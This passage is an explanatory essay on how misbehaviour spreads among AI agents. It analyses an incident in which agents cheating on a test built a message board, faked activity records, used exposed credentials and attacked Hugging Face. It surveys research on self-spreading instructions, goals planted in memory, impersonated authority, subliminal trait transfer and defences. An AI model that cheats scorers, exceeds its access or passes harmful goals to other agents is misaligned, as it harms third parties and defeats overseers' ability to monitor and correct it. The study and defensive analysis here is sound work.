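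Some behaviour recurred even when contact was impossible. After OpenAI erased the first board, new agents built another within three days of the new store coming online. About five to seven hours later, one of the new agents started what became the main board, without knowing about the other. Agents had also shown interest in Hugging Face before the July attack. On May 13, an agent in a training run guessed that a file it needed might be there, and used a stranger's exposed credentials to look for it. Agents did much the same on May 26, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that work to the July attack.

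This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that even different models make many of the same mistakes. Copies of one model presumably share more, so they may make the same mistake without influencing one another.

Much of the attack stemmed from the agents' mistaken belief that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents had worked out how to generate the secret code for any task within hours of founding the board, but they kept going because of this belief. Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 had joined to get information about the scorer or access to it. Some agents had picked up the belief from the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and agents repeated it to one another on the board. An operator who found the same error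 in 97 agents could not tell from the error alone how many had copied it from other agents.

### The case for contagion

A common cause is a weaker explanation for what happened on the morning of July 11. The agents had been working on the same tasks with the same models for hours or days before most of them turned to Hugging Face, soon after one agent posted a working attack. The post made new information available to them while their shared circumstances stayed the same.

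Two days earlier, some agents had wanted to fake entries in their own activity records, again to fool the scorer. At least three seem to have worked out how to do it independently, but their methods did not spread. On the afternoon of July 9, another agent posted ready-made code for doing it, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had faked an entry. Sharing a model and a motive was enough for a few agents to fake entries on their own, but most did so after another agent had shown them how. The investigators had to reconstruct the times of these events, so the order of the earliest cases is uncertain.

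The agents' written reasoning shows influence more directly. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited both a common cause, the impossible task, and its contact with peers. OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until a second agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The investigators used an AI system to sort the reasons of 100 agents. It classified 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The system could give an agent several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

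Contact sometimes led agents to show restraint, too. One agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and asked on the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped it. A different agent read about the malicious datasets on Hugging Face and decided to stay out of the attack. Exposure to the board therefore did not prove that an agent had joined the attack, even at its height.

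The evidence suggests that different parts of the incident had different causes. Impossible tasks and shared training gave the agents a motive and a habit of building message boards. Posts on the board then turned hundreds of stuck agents towards one company at the same time. Training may also have made them easier to influence, since the internal model had learned that working with other agents helped. OpenAI's August account includes both kinds of cause, listing cheating for reward and persistence on impossible tasks alongside unauthorised communication and "agents adopting goals from one another". OpenAI's September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, emphasises models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

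### Why records rarely separate influence from similarity

Social scientists face the same problem when they study friends, who often behave alike either because they influence each other or because similar people become friends. Shalizi and Thomas (2011) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that researchers generally cannot tell these two causes apart from records of who knew whom and who did what. Suppose a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and how they act. One friend's behaviour is then a clue to that friend's trait, and so to the other friend's trait. It therefore helps predict what the other friend will do next, even if neither influences the other. To separate influence from similarity, researchers have to measure every trait that matters or make strong assumptions about those they leave out.

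An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose 22% of an operator's agents are stuck on impossible tasks. Of these, 20% find a message board and 50% misbehave. Of the rest, 0.5% find the board and 1% misbehave. Within each group, agents misbehave at the same rate whether or not they find the board, so the messages have no effect. Overall, 46% of the agents on the board misbehave, compared with 10% of those off it, so contact appears to make misbehaviour more than four times as likely. The difference disappears if the operator compares stuck agents only with other stuck agents.

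*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) measured the error among 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging service, some of whom took up a new mobile application. The study compared people who had similar characteristics and habits but differed in whether their friends had adopted the application. Similarity explained more than half of what had looked like contagion, and simpler methods had overestimated influence by 300% to 700%. These figures come from one product on one network, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions among agents, but they show that the correction can be large.

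An operator can rule out a message as the cause of an agent's misbehavior if the agent misbehaved before reading it. Misbehavior after reading the message doesn't prove that the message caused it, because two agents with the same task may reach the same idea an hour apart without any contact. This check also requires accurate times. OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, so the investigators estimated other times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on known times, the median error of their estimates was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

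Reasoning records sometimes show whether one agent copied another. Two agents on the board separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. Some hours later, a third agent opened another agent's mailbox, remarked on the new convention and set up its own. The investigators could count that case as copying because the third agent had written down where it got the idea. Most cases are less clear, and an agent's stated reason may not be the real one.

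Comparing agents that reached the board with copies that did not would give stronger evidence, because it would remove the effects of model and task. OpenAI ran many agents with the same model and even the same task, and most never reached the board. Some bias would remain, because agents that found the board were probably already exploring more aggressively. To remove that bias, an operator would have to choose at random which agents can reach a channel, before any of them starts looking for it.

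Operators of AI agents can replay the moment of contact, which researchers studying human friendships cannot do. They can restore an agent to its state just before it read a post, remove the post, and let the agent continue in a sealed copy of its environment. Because models' responses vary from run to run, the operator would need to repeat this many times with the post and many times without it. The difference between the two rates of misbehaviour is the effect of the post on that agent. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how behaviour spreads between agents, but a replay would measure the effect in a particular incident.

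Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. This was sensible containment, but it removed the best way to find out how much the messages had mattered. OpenAI did run one experiment on the shared conditions. In preliminary tests, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by up to a factor of 100 when they had the instructions and software set-up that customers' agents use. This shows that changing what all the agents share can prevent most of the misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much the board added.

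At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, probably because something outside had shut them down. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. This is only weak evidence that the other agents depended on the coordinators. Many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, so activity would probably have fallen even if the coordinators had kept running.

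The findings are also uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, classified the transcripts. The three investigators relied on it because the transcripts were far too long for them to read, and they checked what they could by hand. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They didn't catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have. An operator who uses a model to investigate its own copies runs the same risk of shared blind spots.

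### Suspicion by model and by task

OpenAI acted before it knew which cause mattered more. On July 20, it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, which closed the channel. It also blocked ExploitGym company-wide, which extended suspicion to every agent given that test, whether or not it had seen the board. By July 23, it had shut down all work with the family of internal models involved. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it.

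The last two steps applied to copies of the model, whether or not they had been in contact with the board. A copy doing unrelated work had never touched the board, but it had the same weights and might do the same thing under similar pressure. OpenAI did not treat Sol this way, even though Sol agents had also joined. Customers kept using Sol, and the investigators used it in their analysis. OpenAI says this is because its products have safeguards that were switched off for the test, including filters for dangerous requests and a second model that reviews risky actions. So in Sol's case the company blamed the test conditions more than the model.

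A shared task would have been a much less precise way to identify individual attackers than contact. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, between 4,400 and 22,000 agents had an unsolved one. Even if all 700 attackers were among them, only 3% to 16% of those agents would have attacked, compared with 58% of the agents on the board. But a rule based on tasks or models can work before any contact occurs. It could have covered the July agents from the moment they started, when there was no board to trace.

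OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of work, by type of agent or by task, and is setting new rules for when monitors page staff. Such broad stops are disruptive, and the company delayed training runs for its most advanced models as part of its response. Broad stops also depend on a complete list of related systems. On July 29, six days after OpenAI had reported the whole model family shut down, it found another version of the model still running.

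## How behaviour spreads through open messages, files and memory

The July incident gave no estimate of the transmission probability because nobody could rerun it without the message board. Experimenters estimate this probability by giving one agent a bad goal, letting it interact with others, and counting how many adopt the goal. Published rates range from zero to 100%. Much of the difference depends on facts an operator can look up, such as which model received the message and whether anything went into memory.

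In an early test, *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) wrote an instruction that told each agent to copy it to the next, and released it in simulated towns of up to 50 agents that talked in pairs. In a town of ten, every agent carried the instruction after about five rounds, but only when it also tricked agents into rating it as an important memory. Otherwise it soon died out. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is long out of date, but memory has mattered in later tests too.

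### An idea loose in a team of programmers

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a team of six coding agents that shared a computer, took jobs from a common queue and could message one another. They gave one agent only a messaging tool and different standing instructions, which described a belief and urged the agent to spread it. In one layout, this agent could message all of the other five, and in the other it could message only one, which could message the rest.

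Each agent ran for 30 turns. Before the end, the researchers warned it that its working context was about to disappear and gave it a last chance to write to its memory file. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant the agent clearly argued for the belief, counted as infection. This strict test misses an agent that goes along with a belief but records nothing. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, avoided one infection largely because it failed to write to its memory.

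The beliefs concerned AI welfare, whale welfare, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. The harmful ones spread less than the benign ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the belief in AI supremacy from the planted agent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Haiku agents did adopt the belief about whale welfare, and began writing software to translate whale song.

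Some agents that adopted AI supremacy abandoned their programming jobs and wrote scripts to keep its slogans in place. Openly harmful acts were rare, though in one of 20 trials an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it. Converts often discussed "purging" colleagues that had not joined, and one declared a colleague a "Hostile Artifact". An operator who followed up on complaints like these would end up suspecting the agents that had not converted.

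When the planted agent could reach only one colleague, few beliefs spread from that colleague to the rest of the team. This is probably because of how the researchers made the beliefs. They had a language model rewrite the planted instructions over many generations and kept the versions that spread best when the planted agent could try to persuade everyone directly. That process did not select for wording that agents would repeat once persuaded.

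### Longer chains

Papadopoulos and colleagues then bred new versions of the ideas for a different test, in which an idea had to be passed on repeatedly. An infected agent exchanges messages with a fresh one, and only the agents' files remain after the session ends. If the fresh agent has saved the idea and the directions to pass it on, it becomes the carrier at the next hop. Some of these ideas included an instruction to leave an advertisement in a text file, tamper with a programming tool, delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script.

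The action ideas lost a little strength at the second hop and then spread at a nearly constant rate. Where the carrier had stored the idea mattered more. Each agent had a file of standing instructions that its software loaded whenever it woke. The planted agent, which had the idea in that file and nothing else, infected 61% of the agents it met. Of the agents infected later, 88% had copied the idea into the same kind of file, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. The other 12% had saved it in an ordinary file and infected only 17%. In 68% of their attempts, the carrier itself failed to pass the idea on, often because it had overlooked or dismissed its own note. Their targets seldom refused.

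If each contact passes an idea on with probability *p*, the idea keeps spreading once each carrier meets more than 1/*p* agents that don't already have it. At 55% that takes two meetings per carrier, and at 17% it takes six. Agents in a busy company could easily have that many, so even the weaker kind of carrier could start an outbreak.

The content often changed as it spread. After being passed on several times, a text about American dominance became a note about the agents' operating system. Ideas that had lost their original point spread as well as before. An operator who searched distant agents' files for the original wording could therefore miss altered versions, though some of these would be harmless.

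The receiving model made a large difference here as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action ideas even when the researchers planted them in its standing instructions, and it removed the text and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to the AI supremacy idea in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action ideas as Claude Haiku 4.5. So a model's resistance to one harmful idea is poor evidence that it will resist another.

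Infection rates also depended on the agents' circumstances. Agents with no task and no defined identity were the easiest to infect. Programming work protected agents mainly because carriers focused on their projects and forgot to pass the idea on. Agents were warier when the researchers told them they were on a social network. In a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same breeding method produced nothing that spread well. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts, none very successful.

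Files can carry an attack much further than these conversations did. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack spread through exchanged files in populations of 30 agents. It reached 90% to 100% of agents running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 60% to 80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna. The longest chains of infection were seven or eight hops. But the number of infected agents grew steadily, by about one every two time steps, instead of doubling. That pattern fits an outbreak limited by how often agents exchanged files rather than by their resistance. In such a case, slowing the exchange of files gives the operator more time to investigate.

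### Goals that wait in memory

Persistent memory can carry a goal to an agent that starts later, much as OpenAI's package store did. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay et al., 2026) tested this with 20 scenarios and 11 models. In one scenario, the first agent's instructions lead it to see a folder of documents as dangerous and to think somebody should delete it. The agent can only read the folder, so it leaves a note in persistent memory. Later, a second agent with ordinary instructions starts an unrelated job that requires permission to delete files. It reads the note and deletes the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating guides.

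The whole sequence succeeded in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions explicitly stated the bad goal, with rates ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the instructions described only what the first agent valued and believed, without telling it to do anything harmful or to write anything down, 18% of runs succeeded. No runs succeeded with neutral instructions. These pooled rates cover ten models and exclude Claude Fable 5, because the provider's safety filters blocked most of its scenarios.

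Das and colleagues present their results as proof that agents with strange values can corrupt their successors, but they do not estimate how often this happens. For every model and scenario, they ran an automated search for instructions that would produce this behaviour, and then measured how reliably the best ones worked. The 18% is therefore not the share of agents with strange values that will corrupt their successors.

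As in the coding team, more harmful goals spread less. With explicit goals, 48% of runs succeeded in plainly harmful scenarios and 68% in scenarios where the harm depended on context, such as softening a user's email before sending it. The second group is harder for a monitor to detect, since a note recommending a softer tone looks like ordinary advice.

Age did not reliably weaken a note. In ten pairings of a model with a scenario, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the last. The memory grew a great deal in eight of these pairings, and in five of those the note still had close to its full effect after 100 sessions. It faded in the other three, which involved the most harmful goals. In one of these, a later session recognised the note as malicious and wrote a warning beside it. An operator who traces only the past day's contacts would miss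 the influence of older notes.

Notes also passed between different models. In a scenario about copying a model's weights to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the sequence in one of eight runs when it played both the writer and the reader of the note. When the smaller GPT-5 Mini wrote the note, Sol carried it out in five of eight runs. Sol seems to have been less likely to write such a note than to follow one, so its good behaviour on its own would have been misleading. In 53% of successful runs with explicit goals, the second agent did not tell the user about the harmful action.

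An automated auditor that screened each note cut the overall rate from 58% to 27%. In the subset of cases where all the defences could be compared, the auditor cut the rate from 71% to 34%, and removing the memory tool cut it to 11%. Removing the tool did not cut the rate to zero because agents left their notes in ordinary files instead.

Taking over unfinished work may be riskier still. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a modified model to generate records of tasks that were already going wrong, each with a harmful action pending. They gave these records to agents running on four other model set-ups and told the agents to continue. Depending on the set-up, the agents carried out a prohibited action in 40% to 95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% when they did normal tasks. Direct requests for the same harm succeeded less often,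 by 5 to 45 percentage points.

An unfinished record has more authority for an agent than a colleague's message, because the agent receives it as the history of its own job. The result therefore applies most to delegation and handovers, and probably overstates the danger of a chat between agents. Wu and colleagues also showed that a contact graph can miss the channel entirely. They started two supposedly separate runs of a popular coding agent on its default settings, and passed data from one to the other over a network that both had joined automatically.

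### Bad company, majorities and repetition

Some influence comes from interacting with other agents rather than from any single instruction. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, ran more than 3,500 three-player games in which each player could cooperate or betray the others. Before and after play, they gave one ordinary player questionnaires on 12 traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism. Its two partners were also ordinary in some games, while in others one was told to be kind and the other to lie and do anything to win.

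After games with ordinary partners, Llama 3.3 70B's scores on the four antisocial traits rose by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 35 after games with the mixed partners. DeepSeek V3.2's scores rose by about 14 points with ordinary partners and 23 with mixed ones. So more than half of DeepSeek's change came with the competitive game and would have appeared without bad partners, which is a small example of the common-cause problem. Qwen 2.5 72B's antisocial scores mostly fell in both settings, and gpt-oss-120b's barely moved. The scores come from answers to yes-or-no questions, and an agent that gives worse answers may not act worse.

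Numbers matter as well. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw everyone else's opinion and stated its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost all the results. If *m* is the group's balance of opinion, from −1 (all for the second opinion) to 1 (all for the first), an agent chooses the first opinion with probability

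*P*(*m*) = ½(1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]),

where *β* is the pull of the majority and *h* is the model's own leaning. Take invented values of *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second, it picks the first only 6% of the time, and the group can stay stuck on an opinion that its members lean against.

Groups could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and on 30% with ChatGPT. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, even 225 such agents shifted the group only temporarily. "Misaligned" here means contrary to the group's own leaning, and many of the opinions were ordinary political ones. Still,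 the lasting switch suggests that removing a flagged agent may not remove its influence.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) measured the effect of particular messages by replaying decisions with some messages deleted. Agents on a software project wrote their own messages and had a rule to keep audit logging on. They switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions, 485 of which Chidichimo could analyse. When Chidichimo replayed these 485 with all the messages intact, the agents broke the rule 98% of the time. Deleting a well-chosen group of messages cut this to 9%.

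Another agent's message was among the causes in 74% of the cases. In 61%, several messages each gave enough support for the violation on their own. When the most important message was deleted in those cases, violations still occurred in 93% of repeats. An operator may therefore find that no single agent was responsible for corrupting another, and that four other agents are still repeating the likeliest suspect's message after it is quarantined.

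Repetition is also easy to fake. On Microsoft Research's platform, one attacker used three accounts with official-sounding names to tell the same agent about an invented audit, and each account said the other two could confirm it. The agent heard from all three within eight seconds, and replied with a list of five agents it had been messaging and a summary of each conversation. Other agents recognised the trick, and one objected that several accounts making the same claim did not prove they had any authority.

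### What protection costs

Papadopoulos and colleagues nearly stopped infection by adding a one-paragraph warning about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" to agents' standing instructions. Infection stayed rare even when they bred new ideas to defeat the warning. The warned agent often persuaded the infected one to clean up its own instructions. Contact with a flagged agent can thus leave both safer if the other agent has been warned.

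Wariness also spread unprompted on Microsoft Research's platform. After the attacks began, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before.

General safety instructions can also make agents less willing to follow harmless requests, though. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents and gave one an instruction meant to cause an explosion. They ran each combination of model and defence 36 times. Without a defence, 23% of runs across five OpenAI models ended in an explosion. Telling every agent to watch for malicious messages cut this to between 12% and 13%. But the agents' willingness to follow harmless, unusual requests fell from 87% to 52%, or to 61% when the instructions also told them to alert their colleagues.

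Peigné and colleagues did better with "vaccines", which are false memories of having received a malicious message and handled it safely. The best version cut explosions to 10% and left cooperation at 88%. All of these models are now old, and following odd requests is a rough measure of cooperation. The averages also hide that the safety instructions made explosions more common on GPT-3.5. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that repeating a player's original instructions during the game often made its answers more antisocial.

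For an operator worried about twenty counterparties, a temporary warning could be a milder step than a pause. The operator would first need to test the warning on its own models, including on the unusual but legitimate requests they receive.

### How often misbehaviour starts

Researchers measured nearly all of these transmission rates after planting a bad agent, message or record, so the rates don't measure how common corrupt agents are in practice. For example, the 58% from Das and colleagues is not the chance that any given agent with a memory file is corrupt.

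Rates of misbehaviour vary widely across the few tests without a planted culprit. In Chidichimo's software task, agents broke the rule in 13% of decisions under neutral conditions and 40% when they had an incentive to break it. In a second task, where agents had to confirm identities before approving requests, none of 1,800 decisions broke the rule. In Li (2026), *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, agents traded on behalf of separate owners over long periods without being provoked. A language model classed 12.6% of their emails as misaligned. Each of the 20 runs contained at least one such email, as did about three-quarters of the individual agents' records.

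Li links the misconduct to scarcity and to how the other party behaved, so some of it may have spread from agent to agent. But in a market where three-quarters of agents send a misaligned email at some point, we learn little about an agent from the fact that it dealt with an offender. Contact is most informative where misbehaviour is rare and spreads easily once it starts.

### Which contacts matter

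The table gathers the main rates. They measure different outcomes, so a higher figure does not always mean a more dangerous contact.

| Test | Contact or condition | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Conversation with the planted agent | Listener saves the idea and the directions to spread it | 61% |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Conversation with a later carrier, idea in its standing instructions | Same | 55% |
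| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Conversation with a later carrier, idea in another file | Same | 17% |
| Das and colleagues | Memory note from an agent with an explicit bad goal | Note written, and later agent acts on it | 58% |
| Das and colleagues | Memory note from an agent given only values | Same | 18% |
| Wu and colleagues | Unfinished unsafe task | Agent carries out a prohibited action | 40–95% |
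| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Exchanged files, 30 agents | Share of agents the attack reaches | 60–100% |
| Microsoft Research | One message written to spread | Agents that obey and forward it | 6 of 6 |
| Peigné and colleagues | Malicious instruction to one of seven agents, no defence | Runs that end in an explosion | 23% |
| Chidichimo | Agents' own messages, nothing planted | Decisions that switch off logging | 21% |
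| Li | Trading by email, nothing planted | Misaligned emails | 12.6% |

These rates change the earlier sums for the invented company of 10,000 agents. Those sums used a 10% chance that contact passes on a fault, which gave a 0.7% risk for a flagged agent's counterparty that had passed the monitor. If the flagged agent carries the bad text in its standing instructions and passes it on 55% of the time, the risk is 3.8%, rising to 20% once a reviewer confirms the flag. If the text is in an ordinary file and the rate is 17%, the risk is 1.1% before confirmation and 4% after. The higher rates come from ideas selected for their ability to spread, so they are closer to a bad case than a typical one. Even so, a reviewer who finds where the flagged agent keeps the bad text can judge much better how closely to check its contacts.

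A clean result from the monitor is also weaker evidence when an agent has memory, because the agent may have stored a goal without acting on it yet. If the operator ignores the clean result entirely, the 20% goes back up to 55%. The operator should check what these agents saved as well as what they did.

Knowing which agents sent material to which still narrows the list of suspects, although an agent that only sent material to the flagged one may be the source of the problem. The amount of contact is harder to judge, because one message was enough on Microsoft Research's platform, while Chidichimo's agents often had several reasons from several sources, each sufficient on its own. It makes sense to count independent sources rather than messages. The receiving model matters at least as much, but the operator needs to know how it has handled the same kind of content, since GPT-5.4 resisted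 an ideology and then passed on instructions to run unknown software.

Of the purchasing agent's twenty readers, any that took over one of its half-finished orders should be checked first, followed by any that saved its words to memory. A reader that kept only a delivery date can wait.

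## Traits and messages that a monitor cannot read

Ranking the twenty readers this way assumes that a reviewer can see what the purchasing agent passed to them. If a harmless-looking price list could carry a bad trait, the reviewer could not clear any of the twenty by reading the messages, and the record of contact might be the operator's best remaining evidence.

In steganography, agents deliberately hide a message in ordinary text so that only the intended recipient notices it. Language models have done simple forms of this in experiments, but it is uncertain how well they could do it unnoticed in everyday work. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output takes on some of that model's traits, even when the output has no visible connection to them and nobody intended to hide anything.

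### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it began naming the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments produced the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

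The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. When training could change every weight, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, the figure was 87%. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly, which counts against the conclusion Nief and colleagues had drawn from a similar gap, that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues suspect that a student with little room to memorise individual lists becomes more like the teacher because that is a simpler change that fits all of them.

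A test can also miss a student's trait if it uses different instructions from those used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves, under a standing instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals under that instruction, but in fewer than 1% under one that called it Qwen. An operator should therefore test a student under the instructions it had in training as well as those it works under.

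### Why the two models must be related

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that share their teacher's starting weights. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait by taking one small step that reduces some error *L*, and call the change in its weights *t*. On an unrelated input, this shifts the teacher's output by about *Jt*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student now takes one step to match the teacher's output, with squared error and step size *η*, its own weights change by

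*s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jt*.

The overlap between the two changes is then

*t* · *s* = *η*|*Jt*|² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait. Unless the input carries no information about the teacher's change, the student's step also reduces *L*, even though the student wasn't trained on the task that *L* measures. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for a single step, which requires both models to start with the same *J*. If their starting weights differ, the overlap is no longer a squared length and could be positive or negative.

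The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may drift off course once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed many steps in a small image-recognition network. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits, on images of random noise. It then read 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% by chance. The overlap was tiny but positive in 78% of steps, and removing it from each step reduced the student's accuracy to 10%.

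Something similar seems to happen in language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love an animal shifts a model's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that the student model learns nearly the same shift. The shift also changes which numbers the model tends to write, in ways specific to that model. Applying the equivalent shift to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers written by Qwen, a different model.

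A trait can pass between different kinds of model, but much more weakly than between models of the same kind. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

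### From favourite animals to deleted files

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits that an operator would worry about. They altered a Qwen model so that it cheated at chess by tampering with the game, then trained copies of the original model on lists of numbers that the altered model had written. The copies tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Copies trained on numbers from models that had not been made to cheat tried to in at most 7%. Another model was one that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Models trained on its output answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on others, so a test without women's names would have missed the trait.

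In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word or number, which logs don't usually record. When a student learned only from the teacher's text, the French habit first appeared after about 3.4 million examples and peaked at 17%. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass a letter-counting skill from Qwen to Nemotron, an unrelated model, and found no transfer.

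Companies often train cheaper agents on the work of better ones, and Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this practice in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They gave a teacher agent a habit of deleting things, set it safe tasks such as listing folders, and discarded every log that mentioned deletion or anything like it. Students trained on the remaining logs chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The students' rate varied widely across three training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. In a simulated system where commands took effect, the students permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of sessions, compared with 6.4% for the original model. An AI auditor that checked the logs one by one did not prevent the transfer.

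The logs as a set did contain a warning sign, however, because the filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' logs but less than 1% of the control teachers' logs. An operator who saw a filter reject that much of an agent's harmless work would have good reason to distrust the rest.

Dang and colleagues also report higher average rates of destructive choices in every pairing of models they tested, apparently including a Llama teacher with a Qwen student. This seems to conflict with the rule that the models must be related, but work logs are written in ordinary language and can contain faint clues that any model could learn from. Feng and colleagues found such clues in a related experiment, where the hidden trait was a fondness for Catholicism and a filter had removed every obvious reference to it. About one answer in 200 still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence".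 When they generated new answers and used a stricter filter, students named Catholicism about half as often. Training on another model's number lists is therefore fairly safe for an unrelated model, but training on its work logs is less clearly safe.

A model's descriptions of itself can transmit misalignment too. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art. They then trained an ordinary GPT-4.1 on its answers to questions about itself. The second model became slightly more misaligned than the first. The increase came from tests of whether a model would disable oversight or frame a colleague. Training on an ordinary GPT-4.1's self-descriptions had no similar effect. Tagade and colleagues warn that misalignment could spread this way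 among agents, but they tested only whether it spreads through training, with one model and one dataset. The misaligned model also described itself inconsistently, so a careful reader might have noticed something wrong.

### What passes in conversation

An agent's weights don't normally change when it reads a message, so none of these results applies directly to the purchasing agent's twenty readers. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect without any training. They first told Qwen2.5-7B to love each of the 1,000 three-digit numbers in turn, to find which ones made it more likely to name a particular animal. For lions, one such number was 613. They then set up six agents in a chain, each talking only to the next, and told the first to love the number and spread that love. Afterwards, they asked every agent for its favourite animal, excluding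 the few conversations that had mentioned the target animal.

A second test used three agents and numbers chosen to make the model more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. The table gives averages over ten chosen numbers.

| Hops from the first agent | How often agents named the lion, relative to random numbers | Accuracy gap between "truthful" and "deceitful" numbers |
|---|---|---|
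| 0 | 20.2 times | 1.0 percentage points |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.0 times | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 times | not tested |
| 4 | 2.0 times | not tested |
| 5 | 2.1 times | not tested |

Across ten animals, the chosen numbers had a clearly stronger effect than random ones in nearly every case up to the second hop, but for only three animals by the fifth. The chosen numbers had very little effect on truthfulness. Having any conversation about numbers seems to have mattered more, since accuracy was 78.7% without one and between 71% and 74% after one. The earlier version of *Thought Virus* had "viral misalignment" in its subtitle. The conference version has "spreading subliminal biases" instead, which describes these results more fairly.

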